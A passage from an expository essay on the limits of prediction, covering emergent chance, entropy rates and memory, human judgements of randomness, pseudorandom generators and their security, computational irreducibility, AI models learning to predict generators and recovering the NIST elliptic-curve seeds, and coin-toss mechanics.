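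Werndl accepts this reply if there is no limit, even in principle, to how precisely anyone can observe. The reply fails if instruments are limited, because a chancy process whose cells are too small to see would also show finer and finer detail until the instruments reached their limit of precision. Werndl relies instead on indirect evidence. Breeders' results with artificial selection support Darwin's account of natural selection because one general theory covers both. Similarly, the success of Newtonian mechanics elsewhere favours the deterministic model of two colliding balls over a chancy model that belongs to no wider theory. The same reasoning favours a chancy model when the well-supported theory is chancy.

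Comets appear to be lawful in this sense, though this falls a little short of proof. The evidence is the success of a whole theory, as one correct date for a comet's return would not have been enough. The historical premise therefore holds.

Two models can match in everything one observer sees and still differ in what a better observer could predict. The person with four columns gives each possible next cell a probability of 1/2 under either model. With eight columns, the forecast becomes certain if the point follows the baker's rule and stays at 1/2 if the counter moves by chance. So people can test whether better instruments improve their forecasts, even if they can never find out whether the world is deterministic at the most basic level. An improvement shows that some of the old uncertainty was epistemic, but a lack of improvement doesn't show that the remaining uncertainty is ontic.

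### Chance in a deterministic world

Some philosophers think chance could exist even if physics were deterministic. In *Emergent chance*, List and Pivato (2015) argue that a system can have objective chances at a higher level of description and none at a lower level. For example, "someone tosses a coin in the usual way" fits a huge number of exact physical states, some of which lead to heads and others to tails. Only one result is possible given the position and motion of every atom, but both results are possible given only the facts about coins and tosses.

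Jonathan Schaffer objects to such views because he thinks chance requires possibility. If a coin has some chance of landing heads, it must be possible for it to land heads given the same laws and history. In a deterministic world, the laws and history allow only one result, so every chance is 0 or 1. Luke Glynn, like List and Pivato, replies that the result need only be possible given the laws and history as described at the relevant level. They disagree with Schaffer about how much detail that description must include.

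List and Pivato argue that chance differs from epistemic probability at every level, so higher-level chance is not just ignorance of the atoms. If a bent coin lands heads in 70% of ordinary tosses, someone who hasn't noticed the bend and gives heads a probability of 0.5 is ignorant about the coin, and can correct the mistake without learning anything about atoms. The 0.7 doesn't depend on what that person believes, which is a good reason to call it objective. But Lewis's principle makes it an odd sort of chance, because a predictor who knew the exact physical state should ignore the 0.7 and be certain of the result. List and Pivato's defenders have to treat that knowledge as belonging to another level.

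If they are right, determinism doesn't rule out chance. Their kind of chance would disappear for Laplace's demon, so it isn't ontic uncertainty, but it does limit predictors with less information. Even a superintelligence can't expect a Brier score below 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if it knows about the bend but nothing more detailed about the toss.

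## Patterns missed through short memory or the wrong description

Observers can have all the measurements they need and still see only noise. They may look at too short a stretch of the record, or describe it in terms that hide the order. Someone who knows that a coin is bent but can't see how it leaves the hand has a different problem, which is a lack of measurements.

Crutchfield and Feldman measure the effect of a short view by counting blocks, which are stretches of L symbols in a row. Let H(L) be the entropy, in bits, of the blocks of length L, where a block's probability is how often it occurs. Then

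h(L) = H(L) − H(L − 1)

is the average uncertainty about the next symbol for someone who remembers the L − 1 symbols before it. As L grows, h(L) falls or stays put. It approaches the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty left for an observer who can look back as far as he likes. An observer who knows the right block frequencies but stops at short blocks will usually think the source more random than it is.

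### Blue, red, red

Suppose a machine releases coloured balls in the repeating order blue, red, red. An observer with no memory knows only that a third of the balls are blue, so H(1) = 0.918 bits. The pairs blue-red, red-red and red-blue occur equally often, so H(2) = log₂ 3 = 1.585 and h(2) = 0.667. Remembering one ball helps because red always follows blue, but after a red ball either colour is equally likely. Remembering two balls is enough to determine the next one, because only three triples are possible. They are also equally common, so H(3) is still 1.585 and h(3) is zero.

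| Balls remembered | Uncertainty about the next ball | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.918 bits | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.667 bits | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0 bits | 0 |

An analyst can also estimate the entropy rate by dividing H(L) by L, but this estimate converges much more slowly as L grows. With blocks of ten balls it is 1.585/10, or about 0.16 bits per ball, even though the sequence has no randomness in it. The 1.585 bits are what an observer needs to find his place in the cycle, and this method spreads them over the block as if they were noise.

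### Order that short blocks hide

A machine repeatedly prints two new fair random bits followed by their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. In each group of three symbols, the first two are random and determine the third, so the true entropy rate is 2/3 bit per symbol.

The symbols 0 and 1 are equally common, and so are all four pairs, so h(1) and h(2) are both one bit, as for a fair coin. Any two symbols are independent, however far apart they are, so an analyst who tests only for correlations between pairs will never find the rule.

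Remembering two symbols reveals only a little of the order, because the observer doesn't know where each group of three begins. A third of the time the next symbol has to be the exclusive-or of the last two, and in the other cases it matches by chance half the time. It therefore matches 2/3 of the time, and h(3) is 0.918 bits. A longer record lets the observer rule out the wrong starting points, because each soon implies a symbol that doesn't appear. Crutchfield and Feldman find that the excess over 2/3 bit shrinks by half with roughly every three further symbols.

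An observer who cuts the record into triples at the right places sees only four of the eight possible triples, and the rule is obvious. If he cuts one place too late, all eight turn up equally often, and the table of triples looks like one from a fair coin. Crutchfield and Feldman give another example of a bad description, using a square wave, a signal that jumps back and forth between two levels. It takes infinitely many smooth sine waves to reproduce it exactly.

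How much a short memory worsens prediction varies a great deal. One of Crutchfield and Feldman's machines has three hidden states and prints 0s and 1s. After a 1, it always prints a 0. The probability of a 1 then rises with each further 0, from 1/4 to 1/3 to 3/8 and on towards 1/2, so a perfect forecaster must be able to count any number of 0s. But counting them reduces uncertainty about the next symbol only slightly, from 0.689 bits for someone who remembers just the last symbol to 0.678 bits.

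The Thue–Morse sequence starts with a 1, and at each step every 0 becomes 01 and every 1 becomes 10, which gives 10, then 1001, then 10010110. Its entropy rate is zero, but an observer who remembers the last ten symbols still faces 0.167 bits of uncertainty about the next, and one who remembers 100 faces 0.010. No finite memory removes all the uncertainty, but someone who knows the replacement rule and their place in the sequence can predict every symbol.

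A longer memory also makes written language easier to predict. Crutchfield and Feldman survey studies of texts such as the Bible and *Moby Dick*, in which the excess uncertainty falls roughly as the memory length L raised to a power between −0.4 and −0.6. At −0.5, halving the excess requires a memory four times as long.

### What looks random to people

In a long series of fair coin tosses, each result differs from the one before it about half the time. People expect random sequences to change more often than that. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) reviews experiments in which people produced random sequences or picked the ones that seemed most random. In most of these experiments, the sequences they produced or picked changed about 60% of the time.

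Falk and Konold suspected that people judge randomness by trying to find a short description of a sequence, and call it random when they fail. They made sequences of 21 Xs and Os that switched between the two letters at ten different rates, from 0.1 to 1. In their first experiment, 97 people rated how likely each sequence was to have come from a fair coin. Another 80 people studied the sequences on a screen until they could type them from memory, and 136 more rated how hard each one would be to memorise.

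The sequences that took longest to memorise also looked most random, and both measures were highest at change rates of 0.6 and 0.7. Average randomness ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with memorising time but only 0.63 with h(2), the uncertainty left after one remembered symbol. In a second experiment, 80 people copied the sequences in pieces, and the difficulty of copying also had a correlation of 0.94 with judged randomness. In a third experiment, with 41 symbols and 175 raters, judged randomness had a correlation of 0.91 with people's estimates of how hard the sequences would be to copy, but only 0.68 with h(2).

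These correlations compare averages for ten rates of change, so they hide large differences between individuals. They also don't prove that people try to encode a sequence before judging it. But they do show that people miss order they could use. At a change rate of 0.7, someone who always predicts a change is right 70% of the time. Giving each change a 70% chance earns an average Brier score of 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 earned by someone who sees only noise and says 50%. People who had good reason to use this regularity still found such sequences harder to memorise than sequences with no bias towards change.

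Falk and Konold predicted most of the results with a simple count, giving one point for each run of identical symbols and two for each stretch of alternation. By this count, XXXXXXOOOXXOOOOOOOXXX scores 5 and XXOXOXOXOXOOOXXOXOXOX scores 7. Their change rates of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from a fair coin's 0.5, but people find the second sequence harder to describe. In other cases, people see order that h(2) does not detect. Most people see the pattern in OOXXOOXX, repeated, at once, but its h(2) is one bit because remembering one symbol does not help predict the next. Remembering two is enough to predict it perfectly.

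### Seeing a difference and naming it

People may notice that two patterns differ but misjudge which one is random. Zhao, Hahn and Osherson (2014), in *Perception and Identification of Random Events*, tested these two abilities separately on 40 Princeton students. Each student saw 510 square grids of green and blue dots for a second and a half each. One half of every grid was random. In the other half, each dot differed from the one before it with a set probability, which ranged from 0 to 1. Twenty students, who heard nothing about randomness, had to say whether the boundary between the halves was vertical or horizontal. The other twenty saw the halves with a gap between them and had to pick the random half.

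The students who looked for the boundary were right 87.4% of the time, and those who looked for the random half were right 75.4% of the time. When the dots changed colour with probability 0.56, they picked the random half only 40% of the time, worse than guessing. Each half held 1,800 dots, enough to favour the right answer by about 19 bits on average, or odds of several hundred thousand to one. A simple program that counted colour changes found the boundary in 97.2% of grids and the random half in 98.2%.

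In a follow-up with 80 new people, those who were told after each grid whether they had picked the random half became as accurate as those who looked for the boundary. Feedback did not improve accuracy for people who looked for the boundary. Much of the difficulty in picking the random half therefore seems to come from a wrong idea of what random patterns look like, which people can correct in a few hundred trials. The remaining gap between people and the program looks more like a limit of perception.

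The task was harder when students had to follow the pattern over time. In another experiment, 40 students watched four lines on a screen that each made 100 small turns clockwise or anticlockwise. They could tell which lines moved alike 71.6% of the time, but picked the random ones only 57.1% of the time. The program scored above 92% on both tasks. Students had to remember more with the moving lines, but they also saw fewer symbols, so memory may not explain all of the drop.

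Zhao and colleagues also found a case that doesn't fit Falk and Konold's explanation. They made grids in which one side of the diagonal mirrored the other, and asked 20 students to spot changes to ten of the dots. The students did worse on the mirrored grids than on the others, which suggests that the mirrored grids were harder to encode. But a different group of 20 students usually judged the mirrored grids less random. People notice symmetry at a glance without remembering every dot. This result limits how widely Falk and Konold's explanation applies, but it doesn't overturn their findings for strings, because spotting a change is a different task from memorising a whole sequence.

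### Randomness as a guess about the source

Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, in *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, propose that people are really judging where a sequence came from. They define the randomness of a sequence x as

log [P(x | random source) / P(x | regular source)].

A fair coin produces eight heads in a row and HHTTTTHT with the same probability, 1/256 each. The two sequences differ in how likely a regular source is to produce them, and what counts as regular depends on the patterns people know.

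Griffiths and colleagues tested what people expect from a regular source. They showed students eight flips with one covered, said that the process was not random, and asked for the missing result. The student's answer became part of the sequence, and a different flip was covered on a later turn. After many turns, the sequences settled into those the student found typical of a regular source. Across 23 students, eight heads made up 6.8% of these sequences and HHTTTTHT only 0.01%. A fair coin has a 1/256, or 0.39%, chance of producing any given sequence. Eight heads is therefore about 17 times as likely from a regular source, as the students imagined it, as from a fair coin, while HHTTTTHT is about 39 times as likely from a fair coin.

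This theory explains why it is reasonable to be suspicious of eight heads. It also includes Falk and Konold's count of runs as a special case. With its two settings fitted to their data, the model raised the correlation with judged randomness from 0.93 to 0.99, although a close fit to ten averages is less impressive when two settings can be adjusted.

Griffiths and colleagues also tested how memory affects the patterns people use. They asked 40 students whether each of 128 sequences of eight flips came from a fair coin. Half the students saw all eight flips at once, and their answers fitted a model that detects both mirror symmetry, as in HHTHHTHH, and a repeated half, as in HHTHHHTH. The others saw one flip at a time, and for them a model that detects repeated halves did about as well without symmetry as with it. Checking for symmetry means going through the flips in reverse order, which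 is hard to do from memory. However, a model with symmetry still fitted six of these 20 students best.

### Short memory and the gambler's fallacy

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely. A gambler who has seen five reds at roulette may think black is due, although earlier spins don't affect the next one. *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events* (Rao and Hastie, 2023) reports that some people, but not all, reliably show this fallacy.

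Hahn and Warren (2009), in *Perceptions of randomness*, argue that such beliefs reflect what people with short memories really experience. Suppose someone watches 20 fair tosses and can remember only the last four. Any given block of four will appear 17/16 times on average, because it can start in 17 places, with a 1/16 chance at each. But four tails in a row appear at least once in only about 47% of 20-toss sequences, while three tails followed by a head appear in about 75%. Blocks of four tails clump together, since five tails in a row contain two of them, so more sequences have none. An observer who notices only whether a block has appeared will therefore be right that four tails are rarer than three tails and a head.

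*A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human RandomnessPerception* (Warren, Gostoli and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on 12 students. Each student watched 600 random 0s and 1s in groups of 20, then tried to produce 600 more like them. The students produced too few runs. Four identical digits, such as 0000, came up about 0.7 times per group, against 1.06 for a fair source. But the same digits looked nearly fair when Warren and colleagues counted only whether each block of four appeared in a group at all. By that count, the students' rates had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a fair source. A high correlation wasn't guaranteed, because it would have dropped quickly if the students had favoured one digit or changed digits too often.

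Sun, Tweney and Wang criticized Hahn and Warren's treatment of the gambler's fallacy in 2010. Hahn and Warren's reply, *Why three heads are a better bet than four* (2010), defended the view that the fallacy is a less serious error than it seems once people's actual experience is taken into account. The counts explain why a long run feels unlikely, but they don't justify a bet on the next toss. The figures of 47% and 75% are for someone about to watch 20 tosses. Once three tails have come up, the next toss is equally likely to complete either block, so the gambler is wrong to apply a true observation about whole records to a single toss.

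### How much data a better mind would need

Greater intelligence removes this limit on prediction more plainly than any other. The order is already in the record, and finding it takes only a longer memory and trying more descriptions. A program that counts colour changes did better than Princeton students on their grids, and a far more capable mind could test many subtler patterns. Griffiths and colleagues mention the binary digits of π, which look random to people although a short program can print them. A mind that compared a record with a billion candidate sequences could recognise π from about 50 binary digits. The chance that any of the billion sequences would match 50 fair coin tosses is about one in a million.

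Most patterns are less exact than π and take more data to detect. A coin that changes sides on every toss is easy to spot, because ten changes in a row are about a thousand times more likely with it than with a fair coin. If a coin changes sides only 60% of the time, each toss supplies an average of 0.029 bits of evidence, so it takes about 340 tosses to get evidence that strong. Williams and Griffiths (2013), in *Why Are People Bad At Randomness*, argue that such weak evidence accounts for much of people's poor performance at judging randomness. In their experiments, people judged randomness no worse than other things when the evidence was equally strong.

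Without a good guess about the rule, an observer has to learn from the record how often each block of symbols occurs. The number of possible blocks doubles with each extra binary symbol, so there are more than a billion blocks of length 30. With too little data, an observer who uses a long memory finds patterns that aren't there. In a record of 1,000 fair tosses, nearly every stretch of 19 results occurs only once. A table of what followed each stretch would show almost no uncertainty, but it would be useless for predicting the next toss. A better mind would know not to trust that table, but it would still have to wait for more data, and the source might change before enough arrived.

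## Lawful sequences that are too hard to compute

An observer can have a complete record of a sequence, a perfect memory and the knowledge that a fixed rule produced every symbol, and still do no better than guess the next one. This happens when working out the next symbol would take more computation than the observer can do. Programmers make such sequences on purpose and call them pseudorandom. A fixed rule produces them from a short starting value, called the seed, but no observer within a stated limit on computation can distinguish them from random ones.

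### A generator that gives itself away

The rule x → (5x + 3) mod 16 multiplies a whole number x from 0 to 15 by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Applied repeatedly, starting from 1, it gives 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then 1 again.

The order looks jumbled, but three successive outputs expose the rule to anyone who knows that it has the form (ax + c) mod 16. The outputs 1, 8 and 11 give two equations, which hold up to multiples of 16:

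a + c = 8

8a + c = 11

Subtracting the first from the second gives 7a = 3. Multiplying both sides by 7 gives 49a = 21, and since 49 and 21 leave remainders of 1 and 5, a is 5. Then c must be 3, and the observer can predict every later number.

Even someone who can't do the algebra might notice that the outputs alternate between odd and even, or that every fourth number goes up by 4 (1, 5, 9, 13). Programmers call these linear congruential generators. Real ones use much larger moduli, but even with a modulus of 2²⁵⁶, the same algebra would still work on three full outputs.

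A designer can make the rule harder to find by hiding part of x. Suppose the toy generator prints 1 if x is at least 8 and 0 otherwise. It then prints 0, 1, 1, 1 whether it starts from x = 1 or x = 5, and an observer needs the fifth digit to tell the two apart. Hiding most of x only delays the observer, who can easily try all 16 possible seeds.

### What makes a generator secure

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao worked out what a generator must do to withstand any such attack. It takes a seed of k random bits and stretches it into a longer string. A test is any program that reads a string and answers yes or no. The generator is secure if, for every test within the budget, the gap

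|P(yes, given the generator's output) − P(yes, given random bits)|

is negligible. The usual budget is polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k. "Negligible" means that the gap eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of k.

Shen gives the example of a 1,000-bit seed that produces ten billion bits. A test with unlimited time would detect the generator by trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seeds, because almost no ten-billion-bit strings can be generated from a 1,000-bit seed. Anyone who saw the seed would recognise the order immediately. The definition requires only that no test with a feasible running time can detect the order without the seed.

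Making a generator secure is much harder than making it pass the statistical tests that programmers normally use. According to Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, a linear congruential generator with 88 bits of state can pass BigCrush, a demanding set of these tests. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) reports that a generator built from a neural network passes most of the tests designed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A secure generator must also pass tests that nobody has thought of yet. Any fast program that uses random numbers can serve as a test. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of quicksort, a sorting method that can make random choices. If quicksort ran measurably slower with the generator's bits than with truly random ones,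 its running time would reveal that the bits were not truly random.

Yao proved that a generator passes every efficient test for randomness if and only if no efficient program can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. One direction of the proof is short, because a program that predicts the next bit that well is itself a test. It could not do the same with random bits.

For the other half, suppose a test outputs yes on the generator's million-bit output one percentage point more often than on random bits. Replacing a million random bits one by one, from left to right, with the generator's bits raises the rate of yes answers by one point in total, so at least one replacement must raise it by 10⁻⁸ or more. A predictor for the bit at that place keeps the generator's earlier bits, guesses the bit at random, fills in the rest at random and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the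 answer is yes and switches it if the answer is no. This prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 10⁻⁸. A secure generator with a long enough seed rules out even an advantage this small.

An observer within the computing budget can therefore expect a Brier score of almost exactly 0.25 on each bit, while someone who has the seed scores 0. Once enough output has appeared to determine the seed, the observer has all the information needed to score 0 too, so the whole 0.25 comes from a lack of computing power.

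### Whether secure generators exist

Nobody has proved that secure pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is one that a computer can calculate quickly but cannot quickly reverse, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because the multiplication is quick but recovering the primes from their product seems very hard. A secure generator is itself roughly a one-way function, because anyone who could get from its output back to a seed could tell the output from random bits. Cryptographers also know how to build a secure generator from any one-way function.

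A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, which means whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A proposed seed is quick to check by running the generator and comparing the outputs. If P equalled NP, finding the seed would be quick too, so secure generators can exist only if P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. A proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to show that secure generators exist, because it might show only that some cases are hard. For a generator to be secure, almost every randomly chosen seed must be hard to find.

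Mathematicians have had more success with weaker observers. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang, 2013) lists some generators whose output looks random to programs with very little memory, and others whose output looks random to circuits with only a few layers.

### Guessing the seed or finding a flaw

An attacker can try every seed or look for a weakness in the rule. A 256-bit seed has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. A quantum computer could search in about 2¹²⁸ steps, but at the same speed this would still take around ten trillion years, hundreds of times the age of the universe. Greater intelligence hardly helps with this kind of search, and each bit added to the seed doubles the ordinary search time.

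Intelligence can help a great deal in finding flaws. The toy generator with a modulus of 2²⁵⁶ has just as many possible seeds, but it can be broken with algebra, without searching through them. Chvátal and colleagues found a less obvious flaw when they asked whether the record of neuron states in a simple model of the brain could serve as a pseudorandom sequence. In the model, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, each of n neurons is either on or off. At every step, a neuron turns on if a weighted sum of all the neurons' present states reaches its threshold.

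Chvátal and colleagues proved that a fast test can tell the network's record from random bits. For a network of n neurons, the test cuts the record into blocks of n bits, one block per step, and sorts the blocks by whether the first neuron is on at the next step. That neuron turns on when a weighted sum of the bits in the block reaches a threshold, so if the blocks are plotted as points in n-dimensional space, a flat boundary must separate the two groups. With random bits, such a boundary almost never exists once there are somewhat more than 2n blocks. For 1,000 neurons, a little over two million bits are enough, even though the observer doesn't know the network's million weights. Chvátal and colleagues allow that the record might still look irregular to a neurologist who inspected it by eye. They quote the computer scientist Avi Wigderson's remark that randomness is "in the eye of the beholder",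 or more precisely in the beholder's computing power.

People trust the generators now used in cryptography mainly because experts have tried for years to break them and failed. This is good evidence that people won't easily break them, but weaker evidence that a mind much better at mathematics would fail.

### Randomness for a given computing budget

Ordinary entropy does not measure how hard a sequence is to compute. If a generator stretches a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits, the output has an entropy of at most 1,000 bits, because the seed determines all of it. The output's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, is also small.

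Finzi and colleagues propose two measures that depend on the observer's budget. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data X and runs within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to record the data, given the program. For the best program, Finzi and colleagues call the first term epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, and the second time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with this budget can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

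"From Entropy to Epiplexity" proves that n bits from a secure generator have a time-bounded entropy of more than n − 2 − nε, where ε is the negligible advantage of the best efficient test at telling them from truly random bits. Their epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with limited computing time can learn, is at most nε plus a constant. To such an observer, a million bits generated from a 1,000-bit seed are therefore almost entirely random, with almost no structure to learn. More computing time usually reveals more structure in ordinary data, but no polynomial amount helps much with a secure generator. An observer with enough time to try every seed could describe the million bits using only the generator's program and about 1,000 further bits for the seed.

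Finzi and colleagues also tested neural networks on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. The networks received random rows of 64 cells and had to predict each row's colours 48 steps later.

- Rule 15 makes each cell the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps merely shift the pattern. The networks learned this quickly.
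- Rule 54 produces a mixture of order and disorder. The networks kept improving as they trained for longer, and the estimated epiplexity was high.
- Rule 30 produces rows that look random. The networks made no progress.

The rule 30 result applies to these networks but not to every observer with a modest computer, since anyone who knows the rule can calculate the final row with 48 × 64 = 3,072 simple updates. The networks struggled because they had to learn the rule from examples and then carry out many steps in a limited number of layers. In another experiment, with only eight steps, a network learned to predict the final row from the first as well as possible. It never did as well at predicting the first row from the final one, which fits the belief that rule 30 is hard to reverse.

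### When there is no shortcut

Even an observer who knows both the rule and the starting state may have to calculate every step. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who made rule 30 famous, called this computational irreducibility. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that for many simple processes, no method can find the outcome much faster than running the process.

The toy generator is reducible. Two steps of it turn x into (9x + 2) mod 16, and four steps turn x into (x + 4) mod 16. Each time the rule is combined with itself, the number of steps doubles, so about 30 doublings reach a billion steps even when the modulus is enormous. Rule 30 seems to have no such shortcut. When it starts from a single black cell in a white row, the colours in that cell's column begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, with 1 for black. Wolfram tried many methods and found no pattern in this column that would let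 him skip ahead.

Failing to find a shortcut for rule 30 or a natural process doesn't prove that none exists. Computer scientists have proved that some problems can't be solved in many fewer than a given number of steps, but they constructed those problems for the proof. Irreducibility also applies more to the details of an outcome than to its broad features. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, small patterns move and collide in regular ways. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer who lacks the computing power to simulate every cell can learn to predict these patterns instead.

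Nothing is hidden in an irreducible process, whereas the seed of a secure generator stays hidden from anyone who sees only the output. A predictor can therefore learn the outcome of an irreducible process early if its computer runs faster than the process does. A superintelligence's advantage over people here would come from faster machines, not cleverer reasoning.

### Betting on digits that nobody has computed

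A reasoner who can't finish a calculation may still have to bet on the result. The definition of π determines whether its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit is a 7, but no one is going to calculate that digit. Standard probability theory gives little guidance, because it requires the reasoner to assign a probability of 1 to anything that follows from the axioms and 0 to anything that contradicts them, which would mean already knowing the digit.

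In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements as market prices. A contract pays one dollar if a statement turns out to be true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for that statement. The reasoner does well if no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

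Suppose each contract is a bet that a particular digit of π is a 7, and the contracts cover digits further and further out. Suppose also that a tenth of the digits are 7s and no efficient trader can find a pattern in where they fall. If the reasoner kept pricing the contracts at 15 cents, a trader could sell every one and gain an average of 5 cents on each. The reasoner can prevent this only if its prices approach 10 cents. When a proof or calculation settles a digit, the price of that digit's contract moves towards $0 or $1.

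Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Their result still shows that a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to facts that are already settled. A reasoner with more computing power could be certain about more digits, but it should assign the same probabilities as everyone else to the digits it cannot compute.

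### What AI has seen through

Tao and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to continue sequences from linear congruential generators, then tested them on values of a and c that weren't in the training data. One layer was enough for a modulus of 2,048, and two layers were enough for moduli up to 2³². When the modulus was also absent from the training data, the networks needed at least three layers, and they succeeded with moduli up to 2¹⁶.

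Tao and colleagues examined how the networks made their predictions. When the modulus is a power of two, the last binary digit of the output repeats every two steps, the last two digits repeat every four, and so on. The network looks back by the largest power of two that the record allows, copies the final digits that must match, and works out the others. The toy generator's rise by 4 at every fourth number is the same regularity. The number of outputs the networks needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus. The algebra for the toy generator needs only three outputs for any such modulus, so the networks had found real structure but used it inefficiently.

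In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) studied permuted congruential generators, which scramble a hidden number before outputting part of it. Their networks predicted these generators for moduli up to 2²². When a generator with a modulus of 2¹⁶ output only the top bit of its unscrambled hidden number, a network still predicted the 256th output correctly 95% of the time. For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, training stalled unless the network had first been trained on a smaller generator.

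To predict a scrambled generator with over 90% accuracy, the networks needed a number of earlier outputs equal to about half the square root of the modulus. For a modulus of 2²², that is 1,024 outputs. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used scientific computing library, has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the same relation held there, a network would need about nine billion billion outputs. Cryptographers already had a much better method. In 2020, Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues recovered this generator's hidden state from 512 bytes of output, using at most 20,000 hours of processor time. Tao and Barkeshli note that such attacks assume the modulus and multiplier are known, whereas their networks had to predict generators with unfamiliar multipliers.

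In October 2026, an AI model solved a puzzle about the origin of some numbers in practical use. Much of the web's security relies on elliptic curves, which are equations with carefully chosen coefficients. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), NIST adopted a set of these curves in 2000, using seeds that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. A hash function turned each seed into a coefficient. Because hash functions are meant to be hard to reverse, nobody should have been able to choose a curve first and work back to a seed. But the NSA could have tried many seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness, so people wanted to know where the seeds came from. An NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and amateur investigators looked for the phrase.

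An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the seeds' true origin in less than half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), Claude set the joke aside and compared the seeds with 34 combinations of random-number generators from the 1990s. In several seeds, the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which is typical of a linear congruential generator in the C programming language's standard library. The seeds of the most widely used curves kept less of each output, so Claude reconstructed the generator's hidden state with lattice reduction, a technique for finding small whole-number solutions to equations.

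It then ran the generator backwards. The toy generator is also easy to reverse. Subtracting 3, multiplying by 13 and taking the remainder after dividing by 16 turns 8 back into 1. The recovered starting values were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result by writing the procedure himself. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

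A coincidence is practically impossible, because the generator has a 48-bit state and each seed has 160 bits, so a random seed would match some state with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹¹². The discovery also makes a hidden weakness much less likely. Valsorda mentions a theoretical attack that would have required 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of the roughly 2²⁶ seconds in two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after that second, it would have had only about 30 bits. Some details remain unexplained, including why about half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard.

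The seeds had been public for 26 years, and Claude explained them without new measurements. It succeeded because the generator was weak and the clock offered few possible starting points. If the NSA had used a secure generator seeded with 256 truly random bits, there would still have been a fact about where the numbers came from, and our uncertainty about it would still have been epistemic. But if such generators are as strong as cryptographers believe, no mind that obeys the laws of physics, not even a superintelligence, could have worked out the origin from the published numbers without finding a copy of those 256 bits.

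## Small measurement errors that grow

Anyone who knew exactly how fast a coin left the thumb and how fast it was spinning could work out the result with school mechanics. People can't predict tosses because they can't measure or control the launch finely enough.

### Coins and roulette wheels

In *The Probability of Heads*, Keller (1986) considers a very thin coin that starts heads up, leaves the hand with upward speed u, spins end over end at a rate ω and lands in sand or mud without bouncing. It stays in the air for about 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so it turns through an angle of about 2uω/g. It lands heads up if that angle is within a quarter-turn of a whole number of turns.

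The statistician Persi Diaconis watched typical tosses under a strobe light for Keller and found a spin of about 38 turns a second. A coin that rises one foot stays up for half a second, so at this rate it makes 19 turns and lands heads. At 38.6 turns a second it would make 19.3 turns and land tails. An error of less than 2% in the spin is enough to make the prediction wrong.

On a chart of the coin's upward speed u against its spin rate ω, the launches that give heads and those that give tails form alternating strips, which get narrower as u and ω increase. Keller proved that for any continuous spread of launches, the probability of heads approaches 1/2 as the launches get faster, because about half of the launches in every small patch of the chart then give heads. The coin starts heads up every time, so the 1/2 comes from the mechanics and not from any symmetry in the launch.

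The results do not spread out like this if the thrower repeats the launch precisely. Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a coin-flipping machine, and Texas Public Radio's *the not so random coin toss* (2004) reports that a coin lands exactly the same way each time if its launch is exactly the same. According to Science News, some magicians can get heads on every toss with an ordinary coin.

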